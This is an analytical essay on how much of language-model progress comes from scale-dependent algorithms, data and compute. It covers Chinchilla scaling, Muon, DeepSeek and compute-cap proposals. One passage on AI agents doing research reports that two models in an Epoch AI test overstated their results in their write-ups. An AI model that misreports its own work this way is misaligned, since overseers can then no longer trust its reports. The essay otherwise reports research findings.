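In 2020, OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute (C) to train a larger model, with the number of weights growing as C^0.73 and the amount of training text as C^0.27. DeepMind recommended in its 2022 Chinchilla paper that the two grow at about the same rate. Later studies traced OpenAI's mistake to the small models in its experiments, its failure to count some of the weights, and a training setting it kept the same for every model size.

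DeepMind's formula for the error of a model with N weights, trained on D word fragments, is

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

Under OpenAI's rule, a developer with 10²³ FLOP would train a model with about 220 billion weights on 75 billion fragments. The second term is 0.06 and the third is 0.37, so most of the removable error comes from having too little text. The best division is about 15 billion weights and 1.1 trillion fragments, which reduces the sum of the two terms from 0.43 to 0.32. A developer following DeepMind's advice could match the larger model with about a seventh of the compute. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the same change reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 1.2, so the mistake was hard to detect in small runs.

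How much this saved in practice is less clear, because Gundlach and colleagues had to assume that developers followed OpenAI's rule until 2022. OpenAI followed it only loosely for GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion fragments. The rule would have given it about 510 billion weights and 100 billion fragments. By DeepMind's formula, a better balance between weights and fragments would have cut GPT-3's compute by a factor of about 3. The factor would have been about 11 if OpenAI had followed its own rule exactly.

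### Where the total comes from

Combining these results, Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain over the LSTM for 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the later parts of the transformer | 2.6 | 12% |
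| All changes | 3,360 | 100% |

The transformer and the Chinchilla correction are both scale-dependent, and together they account for 88 percent of the gain on a log scale. The total gain is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier study's estimate of 22,000. The difference could come from better data, many small untested improvements, or errors in either estimate.

Algorithms improved much less for small training runs. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, they became perhaps 20 times more efficient over the whole period, while Moore's law would make hardware 32 times more efficient in ten years. People training small models therefore gained more from better chips than from better ideas.

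The results also show that a rate of algorithmic progress means little unless we know what the new models are compared with. Suppose a company trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year and changes only the amount of compute. Its algorithms appear to improve by about 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold every year.

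### How reliable the result is

None of the LSTM runs used much more than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figures for 2023 extend the curves to about 100,000 times as much compute. In his review for Epoch AI, which discussed the first version, Ho called this "heroically extrapolating". Extending the curves this far makes the result very sensitive to small inaccuracies in the exponents. Even with the curves fixed to the measured errors at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would be 485 if the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller, and about 36,000 if it were 25 percent larger.

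There is more reason to trust that the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the measured gain than to trust any particular total. Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for the 2026 ICML conference gave a total of 6,930 for the same period, about twice the figure in the revised paper. The share from the two changes has been much more stable. It was close to 90 percent in the conference abstract, and MIT FutureTech, the laboratory where most of the team works, reported 91 percent for the first version of the paper, which extrapolated to the larger budgets of 2025. The two changes also account for most of the gain across the range of exponents that the team tried.

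Another objection is that the one-layer LSTM was too weak a comparison. The team also trained two-layer LSTMs, which did worse at every size tested and had a lower exponent. This answers the objection for small models, but more layers might still help at a thousand times the size. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time learning how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. But the experiments used passages of only 128 fragments, and LSTMs have the most trouble with distant words, so longer passages would probably have favoured the transformer.

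The 352-fold gain also reflects several ideas. The LSTM in the experiments had no attention, so the step to the transformer adds attention, residual shortcuts and a form of normalisation all at once. Nobody has measured how much each contributes to the gain at large scale.

Mixture of experts may also be scale-dependent. Forethought cites one study that estimates a 7-fold gain in runs of 10²² FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold gain in runs of 10²⁰ FLOP. Both found that the gain grows with compute. Replacing its factor of 2 with 7 would raise the total to nearly 12,000, and three scale-dependent changes would then account for about 97 percent of it on a log scale.

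The link between compute and algorithms could also run in the other direction. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because they knew runs were getting larger. If compute had stayed fixed, they might have found ways to make better use of small runs, as university laboratories do to some extent today. We can't tell from the past decade how many such methods exist, because few of the best-funded teams were looking for them.

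### Data and post-training

The experiments compared designs on the same text, but training data have also changed a lot. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Developers now start with scrapes of the whole web and use other models to select the most useful pages or to write new text. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that such work on data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress.

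Patel and Han (2026) compared the effects of newer data and newer model designs in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose one published design and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained different combinations of the two, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data gave a gain of 12 and the newest design a gain of 3.7. The comparison starts with GPT-2, so it leaves out the change from LSTMs to transformers.

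The two gains again combine to less than their product, which is 44. The joint improvement was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Their datasets may also matter less in large runs. A small model benefits from carefully selected text because it can't learn much, whereas a large one may do better with more text of lower quality. Forethought cites a paper which found that, with enough compute, it's best not to filter the data at all.

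Patel and Han also caution that work on model design mattered, mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable by preventing training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. They compare the models of 2019 to sailboats and today's to container ships, which may be no faster but carry far more cargo. A measurement at 10¹⁹ FLOP misses most of this benefit, since even the older designs work at that size.

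The NanoGPT speedrun competition provides a test with fixed data. Contestants train a small language model to a set error as quickly as they can on eight H100s, and publish their methods. Hans Gundlach estimated in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* that, by this measure, methods have improved about 1.6-fold a year since 2019. Most records beat the previous one by a modest amount, and the gains were no larger for a model nearly three times the size. This looks much more like Hanson's picture of many small contributions.

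But the contestants' methods may work only at that size, and the rules don't allow large design changes. For 2019 to 2023, the speedrun implies a gain of 6.8, compared with 2.85 in Gundlach's experiments. He thinks some of the gap comes from tricks that wouldn't work elsewhere, but also that his experiments probably missed some real improvements.

Gundlach is less convinced than Patel and Han that data quality explains most of the progress. He estimates that better text accounted for a factor of 2 to 4 between GPT-2 and later copies of it. His estimate rises to about 10 if it includes using the text better, such as training on new pages instead of repeating the same ones many times.

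These figures mostly cover pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training follows, and includes learning from human feedback and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In 2025, Ho and a colleague estimated for Epoch AI that the first reasoning models brought about a tenfold gain on difficult science and mathematics questions. These models also use more compute for each answer, so the gain isn't simply a saving in compute.

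Forethought expects the gains from post-training to depend on scale too. Reinforcement learning needs a model that sometimes succeeds, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. Small models also improve less before they plateau. But nobody has measured the compute-equivalent gain from post-training at a range of scales, as Gundlach and colleagues did for pretraining.

### Two attempts to add everything up

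In his review, Ho guessed that better methods and data now reduce the compute needed for a given ability about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Published estimates ranged from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. He found his own guess hard to explain because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, have fairly similar designs, yet they came out almost six years apart, which at tenfold a year implies a millionfold gain. He thought that better data and ideas whose benefit depends on scale each explained part of the gain, but that together they might not explain all of it.

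Ho also noted that models had improved during the previous year without much growth in training compute. This is easier to explain by better data than by ideas whose value depends on larger training runs. Another explanation for high estimates is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. Studies usually count only the small model's compute and leave out the large model's, so the saving looks like a better algorithm.

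Byrnes divides progress since 2018 into five parts:

1. Changes to the core learning algorithm, which he puts at about tenfold, on top of the transformer and the Chinchilla correction.
2. Methods that let models read much longer inputs. He thinks these are very important but has no figure for them.
3. Tuning for particular chips and training setups. This can speed up a careless first version perhaps 20-fold, but it has a ceiling, since a chip can't be busy more than all of the time.
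4. Better data, including text from paid experts and distillation.
5. Changes that efficiency doesn't capture well, such as learning from human feedback, reasoning at length, and handling images.

As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model by Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge questions. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, tuning 2.5 and better data 8. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so they show only that his account is possible.

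A commenter objected that the fifth part can be measured, because if reinforcement learning lets a small model match a much larger one, it has saved compute like any other method. Another commenter listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested. A coauthor of the paper replied that the study covered only 2012 to mid-2023, and that many important techniques came later.

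Byrnes was also sceptical of Dario Amodei's 2025 guess that algorithmic improvements were worth about a factor of four a year. Byrnes suspects that such estimates count some gains twice. Suppose a company keeps its chips busy 60 percent of the time, then buys many more, and coordinating them reduces this to 40 percent. If its engineers get it back up to 60 percent, the company may record a 1.5-fold improvement in its software. But its total computing has grown only in proportion to the number of chips, so multiplying that growth by 1.5 gives too high a figure.

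Ho and Byrnes disagree less than it appears from their numbers. Byrnes's tenfold gain over eight years includes only changes to the learning algorithm, while Ho's tenfold gain per year also includes data and post-training. They agree that people haven't found a steady stream of large new ideas about how networks should learn.

### Compute at the frontier and below it

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates how much the scores of 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, depended on compute, release date and developer. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. For the best models, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. The compute used for the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold, while improvements shared by the whole field had the same effect as a 7.5-fold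 increase in compute.

Ideas and data mattered more for smaller models. Among large developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold. Some developers also got far more out of their compute than others. Microsoft's models needed about 60 times less compute than small developers' models to do as well, although this probably owes a lot to its Phi models, which were trained on text that larger models had generated. If so, part of Microsoft's advantage came from the compute behind that text, which the study didn't count.

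The 80 to 90 percent figure measures what separated models after everyone had adopted the same main ideas, so we can't use it to judge how much ideas matter in general or how these models became possible. Nearly all of them are transformers, so the most valuable idea can't explain the differences between them. Mertens and colleagues also assume that a method's gain is the same at every scale. If the transformer makes extra compute more useful, they attribute the whole benefit to compute.

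### Which of the five claims the measurements support

The measurements support the claim that the decisive ideas are few, at least for language, since two changes account for 88 percent of the reconstructed gain on a log scale. The transformer combines about half a dozen ideas, but that is still within Yudkowsky's estimate of ten. The evidence from images is weaker, since the 44-fold gain came in several moderate steps. Data are the main exception, because improving them has involved much separate work on collecting, filtering and writing text.

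These results count against the claim that the decisive ideas need little compute to use. A team with 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained a factor of about 20 from more than a decade of research, while one with a leading company's budget would have gained a factor of thousands. Yudkowsky's definition of an insight allows for gains that depend on compute, but the basement scenario doesn't. Small teams did benefit in another way, because matching the best models of a few years earlier became much cheaper, but that doesn't help them overtake the current best models.

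It is harder to tell from these figures whether ideas give their finders a lead. Mertens and colleagues found large differences between developers, but mostly among smaller models, and compute mattered much more among the leading models. But their data begin five years after the transformer was introduced, when the whole field already had it, so they can't show how large a lead it would have given a team that had kept it secret.

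There is only indirect evidence on how general the transformer's advantage is. A 2021 study cited by Gundlach and colleagues found that transformers also improve faster with scale than LSTMs at modelling speech, which suggests that the advantage isn't specific to text.

The measurements are least informative about who finds the ideas, but the experiments offer a clue. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final versions in three days on eight GPUs, and the transformer's steeper curve was already visible. A small team could have discovered that advantage, though it couldn't have made full use of it. Finding the Chinchilla correction, by contrast, took a series of large, expensive runs.

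## How much a small group can change frontier capability

Eight people at Google designed the transformer, and other labs soon adopted it. Google published the design in June 2017, and a year later a four-author OpenAI paper introduced the first GPT, which was built on it. Google received a patent on the transformer in 2019, but there is no public record of the company suing anyone over it. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had a similar chatbot, LaMDA, but only selected testers could use it.

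"Attention Is All You Need" had eight authors, and all of them had left Google by the end of 2023. Seven started companies, and Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI. Google rehired Noam Shazeer in 2024 as part of a deal in which it paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the technology of his company, Character.AI. The transformer changed every leading language model and made its authors' skills extremely valuable, but none of the companies they started has overtaken Google or OpenAI.

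A small group might change frontier capability, meaning what the most capable AI systems of the time can do, in three ways. It might find an idea that the leading developers adopt, build one of the leading systems itself, or keep a lead over everyone else once it has one. These are separate abilities. "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, which the whole field adopted, but the team did the work on Google's computers, and neither the team nor Google kept a lead because of it. The basement scenario requires a small team to have all three abilities.

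### Muon, from a speed contest to a trillion weights

The best recent example of a small group finding such an idea is Muon, an optimizer. An optimizer decides how to change a model's weights during training, given the rates that backpropagation has computed. Keller Jordan introduced Muon in October 2024 in the NanoGPT speedrun contest, and credited six other people, one of whom paid for most of the computing. Replacing AdamW, the standard optimizer, with Muon improved the record by 35 percent. In a larger test on eight H100s, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached GPT-2's level on a common-sense benchmark in 10 hours with Muon, compared with 13.3 hours with AdamW.

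The weights between two layers form a table, or matrix, and so do the changes an optimizer makes to them. A few strong patterns usually dominate these changes. Any matrix G can be written as

G = USVᵀ,

where U and V only rotate or reflect, and S lists how strong each pattern is. Muon replaces G with roughly UVᵀ, which makes all the patterns about equally strong, so the network also learns from the weak ones. Computing U and V exactly would take too long. Instead, Muon divides the matrix by its overall size and then applies the formula

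3.4445x − 4.775x³ + 2.0315x⁵

to every strength x five times. This takes only matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly. Suppose an update has two patterns with strengths of 10 and 0.1. Dividing by the overall size leaves about 1 and 0.01, and after five rounds both are about 0.70.

Jordan said he didn't know whether Muon would work for models with more than 20 billion weights. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company with far more computing power, tested whether it would. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, a paper with 28 authors, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) reported that the original version's advantage over AdamW shrank as models and datasets grew. When they trained a model with 800 million weights, Muon learned faster than AdamW early on, but some weights kept growing and its advantage faded. They fixed this by shrinking every weight slightly at each step and by adjusting the size of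 each matrix's updates to its shape. With both fixes, Muon matched AdamW's results with about 52 percent of the compute.

Moonshot then used Muon for a much larger model, which it described in *Kimi K2* (2025). K2 is a mixture of experts with 1.04 trillion weights, of which it uses 32 billion for each word fragment. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion fragments, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In a trial with 53 billion weights, the team found a problem that hadn't appeared in small models. Some attention scores rose above 1,000, which can make training break down. To prevent this, the team shrank the query and key weights of any attention head whose largest score exceeded 100. If a score reaches 400, halving both sets of weights brings it back to 100. K2's training then ran without any sudden jumps in error.

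Moonshot also had some luck. According to *Dion3* (2026), a paper on a related optimizer, the software of the time happened to store data in a way that suited Muon. K2's many small experts kept most of its matrices small, and its training was already conveniently divided among the chips.

Muon went from a hobbyists' contest to a model with a trillion weights in about nine months. Jordan's group had found an idea that leading developers adopted, but it gained no lead because it had published everything, and Jordan later joined OpenAI. The idea's effect was also modest compared with the growth of computing. The compute used for leading language models grows about fivefold a year, so halving the compute needed equals about five months of that growth.

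### Ideas that need a large computer to test

Researchers still disagree about how much Muon speeds up training. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned eleven optimizers much more carefully than most earlier studies. They found that the speedup of Muon and similar methods over AdamW fell from about 1.4-fold for models with 100 million weights to 1.1-fold for models with 1.2 billion. They also found that many earlier comparisons had been unfair to AdamW. Changing one setting in a popular training recipe made AdamW twice as fast, which could account for many of the twofold gains reported for new optimizers.

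Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. When they used rules to adjust each setting to the model's size, the speedup stayed near 1.4-fold from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights, but without those rules it quickly disappeared.

Such comparisons are easy to get wrong because error falls slowly with compute. If the error L is proportional to C^(−α), a small relative change in error corresponds to a relative change in compute that is 1/α times as large. Qiu and colleagues use α = 0.05 as an example, where a 2 percent difference in error corresponds to a difference of about 40 percent in compute. A slightly wrong setting can therefore hide a real improvement or create a false one.

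Larger tests haven't settled the matter. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon matched or beat AdamW in runs of up to about 5 × 10²² FLOP, and that its advantage grew when the model processed more text at each step. But Li, Gai and colleagues found in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) that once a model has learned from enough text, AdamW gives better results after fine-tuning, the further training that prepares a model for particular tasks. Larger models needed less text per weight for AdamW to move ahead. A team that measured only the error of small models before fine-tuning would have missed this.

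The same thing happens with many other ideas. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". An idea can also fail in small models and help large ones. Training a model to reason at length would probably have been wasted effort with GPT-2, but it became very important for much larger models. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods may even make small models worse and large ones better. A group without a large computer would reject such a method after its first experiment.

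Developers usually deal with this by testing an idea on a series of increasingly large models and extending the trend. *No Second Run* (2026), a report on training a mid-sized language model from scratch, explains that this isn't always enough, because the method assumes that only scale changes between runs. When the design, data and software all change together, a study that could separate their effects would cost as much as the run it was supposed to make less risky.

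These examples don't show that most useful ideas need large experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each. He found that about half could have been developed with no more than eight H100s. This is good evidence that small groups can keep finding ideas that leading developers want. However, a count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer, and developing an idea takes less compute than proving that it still works in a model a million times larger.

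### What it costs to build a near-frontier model

The teams working on leading models used to be small. OpenAI's paper on the first GPT had four authors, the GPT-2 paper had six, and the GPT-3 paper had 31. OpenAI listed nearly 300 contributors to GPT-4.

DeepSeek, a company owned by the founder of a Chinese hedge fund, seemed to reverse this trend. It released its V3 model in December 2024 and said that training it had cost $5.576 million. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each word fragment and was trained on 14.8 trillion fragments, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a sixth of outsiders' estimate for GPT-4, a weaker model released 21 months earlier. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 trained to reason at length, which did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics contests. DeepSeek later said that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000.

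These figures cover only part of the cost of building a leading model from nothing, though many people took them for the full price. DeepSeek calculated the first by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Its report says this covers only the official training of V3 and leaves out earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the price of the chips. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which would have cost about $60 million to buy at around $30,000 each. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had spent more than $500 million on GPUs in total. The reports on V3 and R1 each list around 200 contributors.

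DeepSeek was small only compared with OpenAI or Google. It built a system close to the frontier with much less compute than the leaders had used, partly because it came later. Epoch AI points out that if better methods and data reduce the compute needed severalfold each year, it isn't very surprising that DeepSeek came close to o1 within months. R1's developers may also have benefited from text written by OpenAI's models, which would mean that OpenAI had paid for some of the training.

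DeepSeek remained behind the companies with the most compute, and so did Moonshot, a competitor that soon overtook it with the help of DeepSeek's published ideas. OpenAI had announced o3, the successor to o1, a month before R1 came out. Seven months after V3, Moonshot released K2, whose design closely follows V3's but has 384 experts instead of 256. On a test of fixing real software bugs, *Kimi K2* reports a score of 65.8 percent, compared with 38.8 for an updated V3 and 72.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In July 2025 K2 ranked fifth on a public leaderboard where users vote for the better answer, and first among open models.

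### A very small model that beat some large ones at puzzles

One person can still build a model that beats some of the largest companies' models at a narrow task. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, published *Less is More*, which introduced the Tiny Recursive Model. It has about 7 million weights, fewer than AlexNet. It solved 45 percent of ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is more than 10,000 times larger, solved 37 percent. Training the smaller model took about three days on four H100s, or at most 10²¹ FLOP.

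The model starts with a guess and a scratchpad, both of which are lists of numbers. A two-layer network takes the puzzle, the guess and the scratchpad as input and revises the scratchpad several times, then uses it to improve the guess. In the sudoku version, the model repeats this cycle three times before checking its answer, and each cycle revises the scratchpad six times and the guess once. The computation therefore passes through 3 × 7 × 2 = 42 layers, but the model has far fewer weights to learn than a network with 42 separate layers. Having fewer weights helps because there are only about a thousand training puzzles, and a larger network would memorise them.

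This is a good example of an idea making up for a lack of compute. But the model learned only these puzzles, from about a thousand altered copies of each one, including the worked examples that come with the test puzzles. It can't write a sentence or a computer program. It also never had the highest score. An early version of OpenAI's o3 had reached about 76 percent in December 2024, and Grok 4 and GPT-5 had both reached about 66 percent by the time the paper came out. No leading developer is known to have built the method into a general model, though nobody outside those companies can rule it out. So far the result is better evidence about solving puzzles than about frontier capability.

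| Case | People | Compute for the main run | Whether others adopted its ideas | Result compared with the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon (2024) | Keller Jordan and six others | At most 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | Yes, in Kimi K2 and other large models | Built no leading model |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 (2024–2025) | About 200 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 | Yes, in Kimi K2 among others | Close to o1, four months after its first release |
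| Kimi K2 (2025) | A company with a few hundred employees | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Itself relied on Muon and DeepSeek's design | Fifth on a public leaderboard |
| Tiny Recursive Model (2025) | 1 | At most 10²¹ FLOP | Not in any leading general model, as far as is known | Beat some large models on one type of puzzle, but not the best ones |

### Whether small developers' models will catch up

Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that developers with small budgets will end up with models almost as good as the leaders', because extra compute brings smaller and smaller reductions in error. As chips and methods improve for everyone, small developers reduce their models' error faster than the leaders, who already gain little from extra compute.

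We can illustrate this with DeepMind's formula, in which the removable error of a well-balanced model falls with training compute C roughly as C^(−0.154). Suppose a small developer has 10²⁰ FLOP and the leader has 10²³. Their removable errors are about 0.92 and 0.32, a gap of 0.60. If, some years later, the small developer has 10²³ FLOP and the leader has 10²⁸, the leader's advantage in compute has grown from a thousandfold to a hundred-thousandfold, but the errors are now about 0.32 and 0.05, and the gap has shrunk to 0.27.

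The arithmetic is right, but a small gap in error late in training can still be a large gap in ability, and in some competitions a slightly better system wins nearly every time. The formula covers only text prediction and leaves out the fairly regular gains from reinforcement learning. Companies with more compute can also run more copies of a model and run each one longer on a problem.

This paper is in some tension with Gundlach's later work with several of the same people, which found that developers with large budgets gain much more from new algorithms. Both can be true. If the transformer makes compute more useful to a large developer than to a small one, the small developer falls further behind in compute-equivalent terms even as the difference in error shrinks. That smaller difference is encouraging for a small group that wants to offer a useful product, but it doesn't help a group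 that wants to be ahead of everyone, because even in this paper's model the leader always has the lower error.

### Whether research labour can replace compute

A small group might hope to make up for a lack of compute with better researchers. Economists describe such trade-offs with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily one input can replace another. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they looked at how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to salaries. If compute replaces people easily, companies should buy a lot more of it when its relative price falls.

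Their two estimates conflict. When they measured compute as the amount of computation, σ was 2.58, which means that compute and researchers can easily replace each other. They then measured it as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models, and σ fell to −0.10, effectively zero, which means that neither can replace the other. The estimates differ because individual operations got cheaper while a frontier-sized experiment got more expensive.

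To see how much depends on this, suppose that research output Y comes from compute K and labour L with equal weights:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

If a team increases its labour a hundredfold and its compute stays the same, its output rises to about 35 times the original level when σ is 2.58. When σ is zero, output doesn't rise at all, because the team can't run any more experiments.

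Four companies over ten years provide very little data, and the companies changed in many other ways during that time. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which estimate is right. The answer probably depends on the idea. A team can develop something like Muon in runs of a few hours, so more good researchers should help a lot. Learning how a method behaves after training on trillions of word fragments takes large runs, and a team that can't afford them gains little from hiring more people.

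### AI agents as research labour

If AI agents can do research, a team of five might soon do the work of five hundred. Epoch AI tested part of this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and that the models hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already had information about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether models can invent one.

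This result comes from one task, and it may not hold for long because models are improving quickly. But it fits a pattern in which agents are much better at carrying out research than at choosing a new direction. Their ability to carry out research is already valuable to a small group.

*No Second Run* describes a newly formed team that trained a language model with 30 billion weights, 3 billion of them active at a time, in three months. Agents built parts of the data pipelines, searched the web for text and compared training records with code changes. In about a month, they helped resolve five problems that spanned data, software and training. In one case, work was divided very unevenly among the experts in two layers, which the average over all layers had hidden. The team made two trial runs before the main one. After training on a trillion word fragments, the models averaged 47.78 on 22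 tests in the first trial, 51.96 in the second and 56.83 in the main run. The data and the training recipe changed at the same time, so there is no way to tell how much of the improvement came from the agents.

The finished model beat an older model of the same size from Alibaba and came second to a newer, slightly larger one. A new team wouldn't have managed that so quickly a few years ago. Agents helped this team use its computers well but couldn't provide more of them, and training took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a two-thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4.

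Agents also need compute to run, so compute becomes a source of labour. A company with a thousand times as many chips as a small team can run a thousand times as many agents of the same kind, and has more compute left for their experiments. Large companies also often build the best agents and can use them before anyone else. A small team gains relative to a large company only if agents make good ideas so plentiful that hardly anyone needs more, or if the team uses agents in a way the company overlooks.

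In the basement scenario, the AI also improves its own software on fixed hardware until a small machine can do what used to take a huge one. This depends on whether efficiency more than doubles each time total research effort doubles, in which case progress can keep speeding up without more chips. Epoch AI describes the available estimates as very uncertain and scattered around that threshold. Anson Ho, who wrote its review, leans against expecting such an acceleration, because many past gains came from using more compute with a few methods that depend on scale. He still gives around a 15 percent chance to an improvement as extreme as a hundred-thousandfold in a year. Even that modest probability matters, because such an improvement would let a team with 10²² FLOP match what others could do with 10²⁷ FLOP and the older methods.

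### Consequences for compute caps and research restrictions

Some people want governments to prevent dangerous AI by limiting the size of training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in 2025, would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 each used about three times that much compute, so the treaty would have banned both. It would have allowed Muon's development, the Tiny Recursive Model and the 30-billion-weight model that a new team trained in three months, which all used less compute than the limit.

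A compute cap becomes less effective as algorithms improve. The draft assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. Grok 4 used 500 times as much compute as the cap allows, so at that rate a training run within the cap could match it in a little under six years. The draft would therefore also restrict research on better algorithms, although it says this may be "controversial and normally a bad idea".

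Forethought argues that such restrictions are less necessary if most past gains depended on scale. It uses the first version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues, in which algorithms became about 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been only 155-fold, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. At the slower rate, it would take nearly ten years before a training run at the cap could match Grok 4. It would probably take even longer, since most of the 155-fold gain came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, which can't happen again.

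However, these figures leave out most of the progress in data and post-training. Ho guesses that all progress together is tenfold a year, which would use up a factor of 500 in less than three years. Some of that progress depends on scale, and developers might lose some of it if nobody could train a larger model to produce better data for smaller ones. But they could keep using text from models that existed before the cap. How long a cap would hold therefore depends heavily on how much data and post-training would continue to improve without larger runs, which researchers have hardly measured.

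If gains depend on scale, restricting research while allowing larger runs is unlikely to work. Forethought criticises AI 2040, a proposal to increase the largest runs from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Larger runs would make scale-dependent methods easier to notice and might make new kinds of method worthwhile. A government could ban papers on such methods, but it would struggle to stop engineers with 10³² FLOP from noticing what worked.

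A small group could have a much larger effect if there is still an undiscovered insight that greatly reduces the compute needed. Byrnes expects a new kind of algorithm that could reach human level with about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a fiftieth of the proposed cap. The draft treaty would require monitoring for any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. At full speed, 16 H100s would finish a run of that size in about two weeks, so a team could do it without owning enough chips to require monitoring. The cap wouldn't stop such a team, though it would still slow down companies that are building ever larger language models.

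In that case, only restrictions on research could help, and they would be very hard to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't easily recognise a dangerous idea, particularly if it comes from neuroscience or from a part of machine learning that looks useless until it is almost finished. A ban would also have to last indefinitely, apply in every country and cover a great deal of harmless work. The case for a ban depends on how likely it is that an insight will let a small group with little compute build a leading general system. None of the four advances or the recent cases did this.

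A strict cap on training compute would also help small groups compete with large ones. By DeepSeek's way of calculating costs, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $1.7 million, which a small company could afford. If nobody were allowed to train anything larger, the leading companies would lose much of their present advantage, and differences between models would depend more on ideas and data. A small team with a real insight would then have a better chance of building the most capable system.
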